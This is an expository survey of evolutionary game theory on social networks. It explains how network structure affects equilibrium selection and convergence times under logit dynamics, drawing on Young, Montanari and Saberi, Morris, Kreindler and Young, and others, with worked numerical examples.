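A network's shape affects how reliably agents coordinate at a given noise level, but not which strategy wins as noise vanishes. Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate with bounded rationality*, study agents who decide whether to join a shared task. For each neighbour, an agent who joins earns 1 if the neighbour joins too, minus an amount that increases with the task's difficulty. An agent who stays out earns nothing. They prove that adding a link always raises the long-run probability that the agents are in the state of highest potential.

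This follows from the Gibbs formula, because a new link multiplies the weight of every state by a factor that depends on the strategies of the two agents it joins, and no state gets a larger factor than the one with the highest potential. In the game with payoffs 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1, three agents in a line all play A with probability 0.65. Linking the two end agents to make a triangle raises this to 0.89.

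Zhang and Vasconcelos find that, for a fixed number of links, a network in which everyone has the same degree does best. At low noise, this is because agents with few links have little at stake and make most of the mistakes, while giving more links to an agent who already has many prevents very few mistakes. The result depends on payoffs being summed over neighbours, so that an agent with twenty links stands to lose more from an error than one with two and therefore errs less at the same β. If agents responded to the average of their neighbours, extra links would not raise the stakes in this way.

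Zhang and Vasconcelos call the state of highest potential optimal and compare their result to the wisdom of crowds, but this state does not always give the highest payoff. If the cost per neighbour is 0.7, two neighbours who both join earn 0.3 each, and two who stay out earn nothing. Staying out still has the higher potential, because a lone joiner loses 0.7 while an agent who stays out when its neighbour joins forgoes only 0.3. Extra links then make the population choose the lower-payoff option more reliably.

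### Two conventions on an infinite lattice

If neither strategy is risk-dominant, the bias is zero and the energy contains only the coupling. Suppose households choose between two equally good market days, and each earns 1 for every neighbour who chooses the same day and 0 for every neighbour who does not. In a finite village, the long-run distribution is symmetric between the two days. At low noise, nearly everyone chooses the first day about half the time, and nearly everyone chooses the second day the other half. Blume and Durlauf observe that these average to an even split, which is the least likely division to see at any given moment.

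On an infinite lattice, by contrast, an established convention may last forever. Suppose everyone uses the first day, and then a patch of households changes to the second. Each link across the edge of the patch is a mismatch and raises the energy by 2, so a patch with *L* links across its edge has a relative weight of exp(−2β*L*). On a square lattice, the outline of a patch can continue in at most three ways at each step, so the number of possible outlines grows no faster than about 3 to the power *L*. If β is large enough, exp(−2β*L*) shrinks faster than the number of outlines grows, so large patches are rare and most households stay with the first day forever. Rudolf Peierls gave this argument in 1936.

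The argument fails on a single chain of agents. A patch of a million households has two ends, just like a patch of one, so it raises the energy by the same amount. Long patches of both conventions therefore appear at any noise level above zero, which explains Ising's finding that a chain never stays magnetised.

On the square lattice, the exact critical value is β = ½ ln(1 + √2), or about 0.44 in the units of *H*. Below this value there is one long-run distribution, in which half the households choose each day. Above it there are two, one with a majority for each day, along with mixtures of the two. A population that starts with everyone on the first day keeps a majority for that day permanently, and the same is true of the second day.

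With the market-day game's payoffs, the critical β is about 0.88. At that value, a household with three neighbours on one day and one on the other chooses the same day as the three about 85% of the time. At β = 1, it does so 88% of the time. With this small change in individual behaviour, the population goes from having no common market day to having one that 96% of households keep.

Even the slightest bias removes the second long-run distribution, and the risk-dominant strategy has the majority in the long run whatever the population's starting state. A finite population has only one long-run distribution even without a bias, but a large one can behave like the infinite lattice for a very long time.

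### Simultaneous revision

The derivation assumed that agents revise one at a time, but sometimes they revise together, as when people all decide at the start of a season. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) studies the case where every agent revises at every step by the same logit rule.

For the two linked agents with payoffs 2, 1 and 0, the answer at β = 1 is quite different.

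| | Both on A | Both on B | Each of the two mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Both at once | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

When both revise at once, Ann's choice today responds to Bob's choice yesterday, which responded to Ann's the day before. Bob's choice today belongs to a separate chain of responses. In the long run their current choices are therefore independent, and they fail to coordinate 43% of the time instead of 17%. If A and B had equal payoffs, Ann and Bob would mismatch half the time at any positive noise level.

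The expected number of agents on A is the same in both rows, about 1.39. Auletta and colleagues prove that this holds on every bipartite network, meaning one whose agents fall into two groups with links only between the groups. The square lattice is an example, since each black square of a chessboard borders only white ones. On other networks the two averages can differ, and Auletta and colleagues bound the difference in terms of β and how far the network is from being bipartite. An observer of a lattice could therefore tell the two kinds of revision apart by checking whether neighbours match, but not by counting adopters. Montanari and Saberi report that at low noise the population still concentrates on the risk-dominant strategy under the changed revision rule.

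### Games without a potential

Many plausible models of social influence have no potential. In an example from Blume and Durlauf, three agents stand in a line and each wants to match the average of its neighbours. Ann and Cleo, at the ends, respond only to Bob, while Bob gives each of them a weight of one half. Suppose all three begin on −1 and there is no bias. If Ann switches to +1 first, her payoff falls by 2, and Bob can then switch with no change in his payoff because his neighbours are evenly split. If Bob switches first, his payoff falls by 2, and Ann then gains 2 by following. Both routes lead to the same state, but the payoff changes add up to −2 on the first and 0 on the second. A potential would have to change by both amounts, which is impossible because it depends only on the state.

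If agents average the payoffs from their neighbours, the game on a connected network has a potential only if every agent has the same number of neighbours. If they add up the payoffs instead, the game has a potential on any network. However, adding them up assumes that people with many contacts care more about conforming, which may be false.

Unequal influence causes the same difficulty. If an apprentice wants to do what the master does, but the master does not care what the apprentice does, the gains again depend on the order of the switches. Blume and Durlauf show that, to avoid this, the product of an agent's β and the weight it gives the other must be the same for both agents in each pair. Differences in private taste do not cause this difficulty, so some households may like the machine more than others do.

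If a game has no potential, the population still has a long-run distribution, but detailed balance fails and the Gibbs formula no longer gives that distribution. In Matching Pennies, an extreme case, one player wins by matching and the other by differing, so one of them always wants to switch, and the pair tends to cycle through the four states in a fixed direction. Auletta and colleagues calculate that each state has a long-run probability of exactly one quarter at every noise level. With less noise, the players cycle more regularly but still never settle in one state.

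Even in a coordination game with a potential, the formula depends on the kind of mistakes agents make. If all mistakes are equally likely and everyone interacts with everyone, falling noise still selects the risk-dominant strategy. Blume and Durlauf warn that when agents respond only to their neighbours, equally likely mistakes can favour a different outcome.

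## How the shape of a network sets the time to convergence

The Gibbs distribution describes a village after an unlimited time. Ellison objected in 1993 that such a prediction matters only if the population gets there reasonably soon. In an example Weidenholzer repeats from Kandori, Mailath and Rob, so many people type on QWERTY keyboards that individuals experimenting independently are very unlikely to replace the layout with a more efficient one within any reasonable time. The wait can range from a few dozen rounds to longer than the age of the universe, depending on the shape of the network.

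### Counting mistakes

Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and independently Peyton Young, found the long-run convention by counting mistakes. Suppose each agent errs with the same small probability ε and otherwise chooses a best reply. A change that needs *m* simultaneous mistakes has a probability of order ε to the power *m*. At an error rate of 1%, a change that takes two mistakes is very roughly a hundred times as frequent as one that takes three, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as ε does. With two conventions, the stochastically stable one takes more mistakes to leave than to reach.

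In a larger version of the rice village, 100 households all plant by hand at first, and the compensation fund still makes the machine risk-dominant. In every period, each household adopts the machine if at least a third of its contacts have it, and errs with probability 5%.

If every household deals with every other, each has 99 contacts, so 33 households must err in the same period, which has a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸. If fewer err, they all go back to hand planting in the next period, so errors don't accumulate. With one period per second, the average wait would be almost twice the age of the universe.

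If the same households are arranged in a ring, each has two neighbours, so one neighbour with a machine makes up half of a household's contacts, more than the third needed for it to adopt. If two adjacent households adopt the machine by mistake in the same period, each keeps it because the other has one, and the households on either side of them adopt in the next period. The group of machine users grows by about two households per period and covers the ring in about fifty periods. The chance that at least one adjacent pair makes this mistake is 21% in any period, so the change usually begins within the first five periods.

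Weidenholzer treats the general case, in which each agent on the ring has *k* neighbours on either side. A block of *k* adjacent adopters is enough to start the spread, because half the neighbours of an agent just outside the block have then adopted. The waiting time is therefore at most of the order of ε^(−*k*), however long the ring is. When everyone deals with everyone, the exponent grows with the population and is about *q*\*(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of agents and *q*\* is the share of adopters at which the strategy becomes a best reply. Leaving the risk-dominant convention on the ring takes at least one mistake for every *k* + 1 agents. On a ring of 100 households with four contacts each, two mistakes are enough to reach that convention, while leaving it takes at least 33.

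This gap also makes the prediction robust to changes in the assumptions about noise. In an example that Weidenholzer takes from the economists Bergin and Lipman, 101 agents all interact with one another and *q*\* is 2/5. It takes 40 mistakes to reach the risk-dominant convention and 60 to leave it. Suppose that agents who are content with the payoff-dominant convention make fewer mistakes, with probability ε² instead of ε. Their 40 mistakes are then as rare as 80 ordinary ones, so the payoff-dominant convention becomes the long-run outcome. On a long ring the same change makes no difference, because twice the small, fixed number of mistakes needed to reach the risk-dominant convention is still far below the number needed to leave it, which grows with the population.

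The mistakes can happen in stages if the population has stable intermediate states. On many networks, states with small patches of adopters are stable in this way. Weidenholzer repeats a comparison with a mouse that needs two mutations to become a bat. The change happens much faster if a mouse with only a flap of skin can survive than if both mutations must arrive together.

### The lowest pass over the barrier

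Under the logit rule some mistakes cost more than others, so Montanari and Saberi add up energies instead of counting mistakes. Let *S* be the set of agents who have adopted the risk-dominant strategy. The cut of *S* is the number of links between these agents and everyone else. Each such link raises the energy by 2, and each adopter *i* lowers it by twice its bias *h*ᵢ. Compared with the state in which nobody has adopted, the energy is therefore higher by

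2 × [cut(*S*) − sum of *h*ᵢ over *S*].

Suppose the agents adopt one at a time in some order. The bracket usually rises at first, when adopters are few and most of their links lead to non-adopters, and falls later. The tilted cutwidth, Γ, is the lowest peak value of the bracket among all possible orders of adoption.

The lowest pass sets the time because high-energy states are exponentially rare at low noise. A population that has to climb by an energy *E* takes a time of order exp(β*E*) to do so, so when β is large it hardly ever takes a route with a slightly higher pass. Montanari and Saberi prove that the best route never requires adopters to switch back, even temporarily.

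The worst starting point may be a state in which many agents have already adopted and a stubborn pocket has not. Montanari and Saberi therefore calculate Γ for every possible pocket, treating each link to an outside adopter as extra bias, and call the largest value Γ\*. Their theorem gives the typical time until everyone has adopted, from the worst start, as

exp(2βΓ\* + smaller terms),

where the smaller terms become negligible relative to β as noise vanishes.

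For the ring with the compensation fund, the bias is one third of the degree, or 2/3 per household.

| Adopters side by side | Cut | Total bias | Cut minus bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.67 | −0.67 |

The barrier is 4/3, whether the ring has a hundred households or a million. The first household to adopt earns 6 instead of 8, and every later one gains by adopting.

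In the complete network of 100 households, the bias is 33 per household. With *m* adopters the cut is *m*(100 − *m*), and subtracting the total bias leaves *m*(67 − *m*), which peaks at 1,122 when 33 households have adopted. The peak is this high partly because each household adds up payoffs from 99 contacts. If households averaged their payoffs over their contacts instead, the losses along the way would total 1 on the ring and 17 in the complete network, or 1 and 167 with a thousand households. With a hundred households and β = 2, the exponential factors would be about 7 on the ring and 6 × 10¹⁴ in the complete network.

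### Nucleation

A new strategy needs more chance adoptions to start spreading on a square grid than on a ring. In an example from Young's *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks* (2016), two neighbours earn 3 each if both use strategy A, 2 each if both use B, and nothing if they differ. Each agent has four neighbours, and everyone starts with B. The first agent to switch to A loses 8, and the first neighbour to follow loses 3. After that, any agent with two neighbours using A gains 2 by switching.

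A two-by-two block of A-users is stable as long as nobody makes a mistake. It can grow only if an outsider adopts A at a loss of 3, after which the next agent along that side gains by adopting A too. The block is more likely to vanish, because a corner agent loses only 2 by giving up A, and its neighbours on the block then gain by doing the same. A three-by-three block also needs an outsider to join at a loss of 3 before it can grow, but it loses a side only if two agents in succession give up A at a loss of 2 each. Blocks of this size or larger are therefore more likely to grow than to shrink.

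Young calls the collapse of small blocks the unravelling problem. Physicists use the term nucleation for the formation of a block large enough to spread. Along the easiest route, the accumulated losses peak at 16, when seven agents have switched, whatever the size of the grid. A larger grid has more places where such a block can form. Montanari and Saberi note that the block spreads at a positive speed once it has formed. The size it must reach depends on the advantage of the risk-dominant strategy, and their bound on the barrier rises without limit as that advantage approaches zero.

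### Slow and fast networks

Montanari and Saberi apply the theorem to several families of network with *n* agents. In their small-world networks, agents on a *d*-dimensional grid have extra random links. The probability of a link of length ℓ falls as ℓ^(−*r*), so a large *r* makes long links rare.

| Network | How the barrier Γ\* grows |
|---|---|
| Links only between agents close together in a space of few dimensions | Stays bounded |
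| Small world with few long links (*r* at least *d*) | At least as fast as log *n* / log log *n* |
| Small world with many long links (*r* below *d*) | At least in proportion to *n* |
| Random regular network | At least in proportion to *n* |

Since the barrier appears in an exponent, the waiting time grows exponentially with the size of the population when the barrier grows in proportion to *n*. The slow cases require a bias that is not too large, which for a random regular network of degree *k* means below *k* − 2. With a threshold of one third, the result therefore covers networks in which everyone has four or more contacts.

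Random regular networks and small worlds with many long links are expanders, networks in which every group of up to half the agents has many links to the rest. In a random network where each agent has ten contacts, a group that makes up a small enough share of the population has almost 8 outward links per member. The bias subtracts 10/3 per member, so whatever the order of adoption, the bracketed term in the energy formula rises by about 4.7 with each adopter until adopters make up a fixed share of the population. On a grid, by contrast, a square of 100 adopters has only 40 outward links.

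Ellison compared a ring with a complete network and concluded that fast change was plausible where people deal with small sets of neighbours. Later results emphasise how the network is connected rather than how many neighbours each person has. Convergence is fast on a ring where everyone has twenty contacts but slow on a random network where everyone has four. Montanari and Saberi show that the contrast between grids and strongly expanding networks also holds for Ellison's kind of noise, so it doesn't depend on the logit rule.

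Networks rank in the opposite order for the spread of strategies than for epidemics. In 1967 the psychologist Stanley Milgram found a median chain of five steps between two Americans who did not know each other. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) compares two extreme networks of 200 million people with 500 acquaintances each. If the acquaintances of different people did not overlap, over half the population would be within three steps of any one person. If everyone stood in a circle and knew the 250 people on either side, the median distance would be 200,000 steps. A disease that passes on in a single contact would cross the first network almost at once and the second very slowly. But a practice that people adopt only when a third of their acquaintances have it spreads poorly in the first network, because each new adopter is only one of 500 acquaintances to many different people. In the circle, a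 block of adopters supplies half the acquaintances of the person next to it, which is enough for that person to adopt.

The waiting time in the theorem runs until the last agent adopts, so it can overstate how long most agents take. In small worlds with few long links, almost everyone may adopt quickly while small, densely connected pockets of roughly log *n* agents have yet to adopt. The theorem also describes the limit of vanishing noise, and at practical noise levels the wait on an expander can be much shorter than the formula gives.

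### Groups that can switch on their own

Young's answer to the unravelling problem uses groups that can hold on to a new strategy without help from outside. Suppose a group *S* switches while everyone else stays put. This raises the potential when

(links inside *S*) / (sum of the degrees of *S*)

exceeds the threshold *q*\* of the new strategy. The ratio can never exceed one half, because each inside link counts towards two degrees. For a two-by-two block on a grid it is 4/16, although every member has half its links inside. For a square of side *s* it is 1/2 − 1/(2*s*), which exceeds the threshold of 2/5 in Young's example once the side is six or more.

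A group can pass this test even if part of it fails. Young draws an irregular patch with a ratio of 0.4125 whose tail of four agents has a ratio of only 0.375. The agents in the tail can abandon the strategy, and the rest of the group may follow. He therefore calls a group *r*-close-knit only if every part of it has a ratio of at least *r*, counting the links from that part to any member of the group.

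If every agent belongs to a close-knit group of limited size, the waiting time has an upper limit that does not depend on the size of the population. A small group switches by chance within some limited time, and once it has switched, it nearly always keeps the new strategy, even if everyone around it uses the old one. All the groups do this in parallel, so a million groups take hardly longer than a hundred. Young's waiting time ends when nearly all agents use the risk-dominant strategy and are very likely to keep using it. The second condition matters because adoption can reverse. Young cites cases collected by Jared Diamond in which small, isolated societies, such as some in Polynesia, lost pottery or bows and arrows after adopting them.

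A group that can decide jointly adopts even more easily. On the ring with the compensation fund, a household that adopts alone loses 2, but two neighbours who adopt together earn 8 each, the same as before. Reich (2026), in *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations*, adds joint decisions among friends or relatives to a standard model of diffusion and finds that whether an innovation spreads depends on how insular people's connections are.

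### Spread without any mistakes

Morris asks when a strategy can spread from a finite group to an infinite population if nobody ever makes a mistake. Each network has a contagion threshold, the largest *q*\* at which the strategy can spread this way.

- On a line with two neighbours each, it is 1/2.
- On a square grid with four neighbours each, it is 1/4.
- On a square grid where agents also deal with their four diagonal neighbours, it is 3/8.
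- In a hierarchy where everyone has one superior and *m* subordinates, it is 1/(*m* + 1).

With its threshold of one third, the machine cannot spread by itself on the plain grid, but with the diagonal links it can.

No network has a contagion threshold above one half. If people adopt only when more than half their neighbours have, each adoption removes more links between adopters and non-adopters than it creates. The number of these links starts out finite and falls with every adoption, so the spread has to end.

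Cohesive groups can stop a strategy from spreading. Suppose agents adopt a strategy once a third of their contacts use it. If every member of a group has more than two thirds of its contacts inside the group, and no member starts with the strategy, then none will ever adopt it. Morris proves that such groups are the only obstacle. His threshold is the smallest *p* such that, whichever finite set of agents starts with the strategy, the remaining population contains an infinite group whose members all have at least a share 1 − *p* of their contacts inside it.

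The contagion threshold is close to one half if the number of people within *n* steps of an agent grows more slowly than exponentially, and if agents far from the origin of the spread all have roughly the same share of neighbours closer to the origin. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Morris places agents on a line, where each interacts with everyone within a certain distance, and adds a hierarchy. If each agent has 50 contacts on either side and five subordinates, the number of people within *n* steps grows exponentially, but the contagion threshold is still at least 50/106, or 0.47, so a few long links do not prevent contagion if most links are local.

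Mistakes can spread a strategy further than contagion can. On the plain grid, one mistake is enough to start each new row of adopters. Mistakes can also spread a strategy to close-knit groups that have no links to one another. A few scattered adopters at the start may also help. Morris cites work by Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that a risk-dominant strategy takes over the grid if every agent has some small probability of starting with it.

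### Predicting a population that has not yet converged

*Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2011) studies how a population behaves before it converges, in cases where convergence takes exponentially long. It calls a distribution metastable if the population's distribution, once it starts there, stays close to it for a given, usually very long, number of steps. Individual agents may keep changing their strategies during those steps even though the probabilities hardly change. The paper also calculates how long the population takes to get near such a distribution from a given start.

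In a complete network with two equally good strategies, the population takes exponential time to reach its long-run distribution. But if noise is low and one strategy starts with a large enough lead, the population gets close to unanimity on that strategy in a time that grows only as a power of *n*, and then stays there for longer than any power of *n*. An observer can therefore predict the population's behaviour over any practical period from little more than which strategy started ahead.

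On a ring with two equally good strategies, the probability distribution over the population's states soon approaches a mixture of the two unanimous states, in which the probability of each is almost equal to the share of agents who started with that strategy. This happens because agents at low noise behave as in the voter model, where each agent copies a randomly chosen neighbour. An agent whose two neighbours agree does what they do, and an agent whose neighbours disagree chooses either strategy with equal probability. If one strategy is better, unanimity on it becomes more likely, and Auletta and colleagues find that a fixed number of initial adopters is enough to bring its probability close to 1, however long the ring.

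### Coordination through local messages

Suppose now that neither strategy is better and that agents can talk before they choose. In *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026) let each agent send messages to everyone within *r* steps. Agents too far apart to share any information choose independently, and because nobody has a prior reason to favour either strategy, a large network cannot agree completely. The question is how many neighbouring pairs end up with different strategies.

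On a line, the agents can form communities of 2*r* + 1 members. The agent in the middle of each community tosses a coin and privately tells the other members the result. Only neighbours in different communities can then differ, and they do so half the time. With *r* = 10, about 2.4% of neighbouring pairs differ, compared with about 4.5% under a similar scheme on a square grid. No agent gains by disobeying, because an agent at a border knows what its own community will do but can only guess what the other will do.

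On a network that branches like a tree, every community has a border about as large as itself. If the first ten levels of a binary tree form a community, more than half its members are on the edge. The scheme fails there for any *r*, and Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that no other scheme can come close to full coordination either, even if agents follow instructions against their own interest. Near-perfect coordination is possible on exactly the networks that can be cut into communities of limited radius by removing a small share of the links, a property called amenability. Sparse random networks lack this property. Grids have it, and so does every network that can be drawn on paper without crossing links, provided nobody has too many neighbours.

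To prove this, Hutchcroft and colleagues measure how much each agent's choice depends on each nearby agent. Two neighbours who nearly always agree must depend on nearly the same agents. If each agent then picks a leader at random in proportion to this influence, neighbours can usually be made to pick the same one, and the followers of each leader form the required communities. The argument applies to any process in which an agent's choice depends on independent random events within *r* steps, so it also limits what a population that starts at random can achieve in a few rounds of simultaneous revision.

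The dividing line is close to the one Montanari and Saberi found for waiting times, although the two results concern different tasks. Having many long links slows the replacement of an established strategy by a better one, and it also prevents local agreement when there is no established strategy.

### Attitudes to risk

All these results assume that agents care only about their average payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, study agents who do not know whom they will meet and who value an uncertain payoff *R* at

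(1/θ) × ln(average of exp(θ*R*)).

A positive θ gives extra weight to good outcomes and describes a risk-seeking agent, while a negative θ describes a risk-averse one. As θ approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average.

In the original rice village, without the fund, a household adopts the machine only once two thirds of its contacts have it. This threshold falls to 45% with θ = 0.5 and to 29% with θ = 1, and rises to 96% with θ = −1. Once the threshold is below one half, it takes fewer mistakes to move the village to the machine than away from it, so the machine becomes the long-run convention. Sufficiently risk-seeking populations end up with the payoff-dominant strategy, and sufficiently risk-averse ones with the strategy whose worst payoff is higher. Mohammadi and colleagues prove this both for equally likely mistakes and for the logit rule.

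A population with mixed attitudes to risk may not settle on a single convention. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two agents earn 4 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A gets nothing and the other gets 3. Risk-seeking agents make up 30% of the population and adopt A once 2% of the others have it. The remaining 70% are risk-averse and wait for 88%. If all the risk-seekers choose A and everyone else chooses B, nobody wants to change. The average payoff is then 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone chose B and 4 if everyone chose A.

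This split is also the long-run outcome, because it takes fewer mistakes to reach than to leave. In a population of 100, reaching the split takes three mistakes when everyone starts with B and 13 when everyone starts with A. Leaving it takes 28 mistakes in one direction and 58 in the other. Both papers assume that anyone may meet anyone, so Ellison's objection applies to them when the population is large and mistakes are rare.

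Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang also ask how a planner could bring about the better convention by making some agents more risk-seeking. The planner has to change enough agents, because making a few of them extremely risk-seeking does not make up for missing the rest. In the example, the number of risk-seekers would have to rise from 30 to at least 76 in a hundred. With fewer, leaving the split takes at least as many mistakes as leaving the better convention, however risk-seeking those agents become.

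## When a better strategy spreads fast on any network

Spread on well-connected networks is exponentially slow in the limit where noise vanishes. Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks*, instead studied agents who depart from the best reply at a fixed rate, such as one decision in twenty. They proved that if the new strategy is sufficiently better than the old one, the expected time until it is widespread has the same upper limit for networks of every size and shape.

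### The response curve

In their model, two neighbours earn 1 each if both keep the old strategy, 1 + α each if both use the new one, and nothing if their strategies differ. A technology twice as good as the one it replaces has a payoff gain α of 1, or 100%.

In other coordination games, α compares what an agent loses by leaving each convention while its neighbour keeps to it. In the rice village with the compensation fund, a household loses 2 by giving up the machine when its neighbour has one, and 1 by giving up hand planting when its neighbour plants by hand. The machine therefore has α = (2 − 1)/1 = 1, although it pays only 25% more once everyone uses it. Without the fund, the losses are 2 and 4, so hand planting has an α of 1 over the machine. The bounds then limit how long a population of machine users takes to go back to planting by hand, which leaves the village worse off.

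Agents revise one at a time, once per round on average. If a share *x* of an agent's neighbours have adopted, the agent chooses the new strategy with probability

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(β[1 − (2 + α)*x*])).

This is the logit response applied to the share of neighbours who have adopted, rather than the number. The initial error rate, ε = *f*(0) = 1/(1 + exp(β)), is the probability that an agent adopts when none of its neighbours has. An ε of 5% corresponds to β = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. For an agent with ten neighbours and α = 1, the response curve gives these probabilities.

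| Neighbours who have adopted | Adopts, ε = 5% | Adopts, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 of 10 | 11% | 4% |
| 2 of 10 | 24% | 14% |
| 3 of 10 | 43% | 39% |
| 4 of 10 | 64% | 71% |

In every row, the higher error rate gives a probability of adopting that is greater than the share of neighbours who have adopted. The lower error rate gives a probability below that share when one or two neighbours have adopted.

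### Why adoption grows on average

Suppose first that every agent sees the same share *x* of adopters. The share in the population then moves from *x* towards *f*(*x*), so adoption grows wherever *f*(*x*) > *x*, which is where the response curve lies above the 45-degree line.

On a real network, some agents see many adopters and others see none. If every agent has the same number of neighbours, each adopter is a neighbour of the same number of agents, so the average share of adopting neighbours equals the share of adopters in the population, *x*. The expected share of new choices that favour the innovation is therefore an average of points on the response curve, at positions whose mean is *x*. This average can lie below the curve, but never below the curve's lower convex envelope, which has the shape of a string pulled tight underneath it. If the envelope lies above the 45-degree line for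 every *x* up to one half, adoption grows on average whenever adopters are not a majority, however they are arranged on the network.

When α = 1, ε = 5% and half the population already uses the new strategy, 81% of revising agents choose it if every agent sees half its neighbours using it. The figure falls to 52% if half the agents see only adopters and the other half see none. In the least favourable arrangement, 57% of agents see about 11.6% of their neighbours using the new strategy, and the rest see only adopters.

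The envelope gives the exact figure for that arrangement. A straight line from the right-hand end of the curve, at height 0.9972, touches the curve at *x* = 0.116, where the height is 0.1279. The line's slope is (0.9972 − 0.1279)/0.884 = 0.9834, so the envelope's height at *x* = 1/2 is 0.9972 − 0.4917 = 0.5055. The margin μ is this height minus one half, or about 0.0055.

### The bounds

Kreindler and Young prove that a majority adopts within 0.42/μ rounds on average on a regular network. In the example this is 0.42/0.0055, or about 76 rounds. For networks with unequal degrees, the upper bound is 1/μ, because the share of adopters rises by at least μ per round on average until it reaches one half, and it can never exceed 1.

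| ε | α | Margin μ | Limit on regular networks | Limit on any network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | Negative | None | None |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.0028 | 149 rounds | 354 rounds |
| 5% | 1 | 0.0055 | 76 | 181 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.0145 | 29 | 69 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.0192 | 22 | 52 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0370 | 11 | 27 |

According to the summary of results, the wait on regular networks is bounded if α is above 83% and ε is at least 5%. With the same minimum ε, the wait on any network is under 80 rounds if α is at least 150%. The summary also includes an example in which a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one, and people reconsider once a week and initially choose the best reply nine times in ten. The new technology becomes widespread in less than seven months, whatever the structure of the network.

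An earlier guarantee for networks of any shape required α to exceed the largest degree minus 2, which makes adoption the best reply once a single neighbour has adopted. For agents with ten neighbours, that means a gain of more than 800%. Allowing for a 5% error rate reduces the requirement to 83%. The method also works, with similar thresholds, if normally distributed payoff shocks replace the logit rule.

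The limit for any network weights agents by degree, as the conserved quantity of the voter model does. On a star, the hub has half the total degree, so the target of one half is met as soon as the hub adopts, even if every leaf still uses the old strategy.

### Coin tosses and copying

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) removed this limitation in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*. Their bound gives every agent equal weight. It also holds when attention is one-sided, so that Ann watches Bob but Bob ignores Ann, and when links change while the innovation spreads.

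They replace the response curve with a supporting line. This line meets the curve at *x* = 1, never rises above it, and starts as high as possible at *x* = 0. For α = 1 and ε = 5% it is

*L*(*x*) = 0.0138 + 0.9834*x*,

which crosses the 45-degree line at *p* = 0.83.

An agent that followed the line instead of the curve would toss a biased coin with probability λ = 1 − 0.9834, or about 1.7%, and otherwise copy a random neighbour. The coin selects the innovation with probability *p*. This is the noisy voter model with a coin that favours the innovation. Agents that follow the curve adopt the innovation at least as readily as these simplified agents, so any upper limit on the simplified agents' waiting time also applies to agents that follow the curve.

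Each agent's strategy traces back through a chain of copies to either a coin toss or the old strategy that someone had at the start. After *t* rounds, the probability that it traces back to a coin toss is 1 − exp(−λ*t*). This probability does not depend on the network, because an agent who copies is equally likely to inherit a coin toss whichever neighbour it picks. The expected share of adopters is *p* times this probability, which reaches one half after about 55 rounds.

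An expected share of one half does not guarantee that half the agents have adopted. If many of them copied the same person, their strategies may all descend from one coin toss, and they succeed or fail together. Arieli and colleagues deal with this by using an inequality from probability theory. However unevenly the agents are divided among the tosses, the share of their strategies that came up in favour of the innovation is at least *p* with probability at least 0.14*p*. If the attempt fails, the argument starts again from the beginning. The resulting limit on the expected time until a share *q* of agents has adopted, for any *q* below *p*, is

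(7.2 / *L*(0)) × [1 + ln(*p* / (*p* − *q*))].

For half the population in the example, this comes to about 1,000 rounds. The figure is high because the result holds for any network. On a large regular network, the simplified agents need only (1/λ) ln(*p*/(*p* − *q*)), or about 55 rounds.

The same method covers several competing technologies. Suppose each has its own inherent payoff and all give the same bonus for matching a neighbour. Arieli and colleagues fix the share of neighbours using the best technology, then look for the choices by the remaining neighbours that make an agent least likely to adopt it. For common kinds of payoff shock, including those behind the logit rule, the worst case is that all the remaining neighbours use the second-best technology. If they were divided among several rivals, no rival would offer as large a matching bonus. The response curve for this worst case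 replaces *f*, and the bound follows as before.

### Where adoption can stall

If the error rate is 1% instead of 5% and α is still 1, the line that fits under the response curve starts at about −0.09. The proof uses this starting value as the probability that a coin selects the innovation, so it fails when the value is negative.

Adoption can stall in this case because the response curve lies below the 45-degree line for adopter shares between about 1.2% and 26%. In a large population where everyone interacts with everyone else, the innovation therefore reaches about 1.2% and stays there for a very long time, since any chance increase tends to reverse. Arieli and colleagues prove a similar result for regular networks. If *f*(*q*) is below *q*, the time to reach a share *q* is at least exp(*cd*)/*m*, where *d* is the degree, *m* the number of agents and *c* a positive constant.

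This lower limit is informative only when agents have many neighbours. A population divided into separate groups of five can adopt quickly even if the curve dips below the line, for the same reason that Young's close-knit groups do. A star network can also adopt quickly. With a 1% error rate, the hub adopts after about 100 rounds on average, the leaves follow within a few more, and half of a large population is expected to adopt within at most about 200 rounds.

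A larger payoff gain or more variability in behaviour raises the supporting line. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) treats this kind of *collective change* as a policy target and discusses raising α through incentives, either once or over time, for everyone or for selected agents. The compensation fund is one such incentive.

### Fast at 5% error, slow as errors vanish

Suppose 10,000 agents have ten random neighbours each and α is 1, so the threshold is one third. Montanari and Saberi prove that the wait in this case grows exponentially with the population. The envelope argument also correctly shows that when agents have exactly ten neighbours and the error rate is 5%, a majority are adopters within about 70 rounds.

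One difference between the two models is the kind of noise. Montanari and Saberi's agents add up the payoffs from all their neighbours, so well-connected agents err less. If an agent with two neighbours has a 5% chance of being the first to adopt, one with twenty has a chance of about 2 in 10 trillion. Kreindler and Young's agents respond to the share of their neighbours who have adopted, so everyone has the same initial error rate. Kreindler and Young justify this by supposing that a shock affects all of an agent's dealings in a given period, so the shock grows with the number of neighbours, as does the loss from adopting first.

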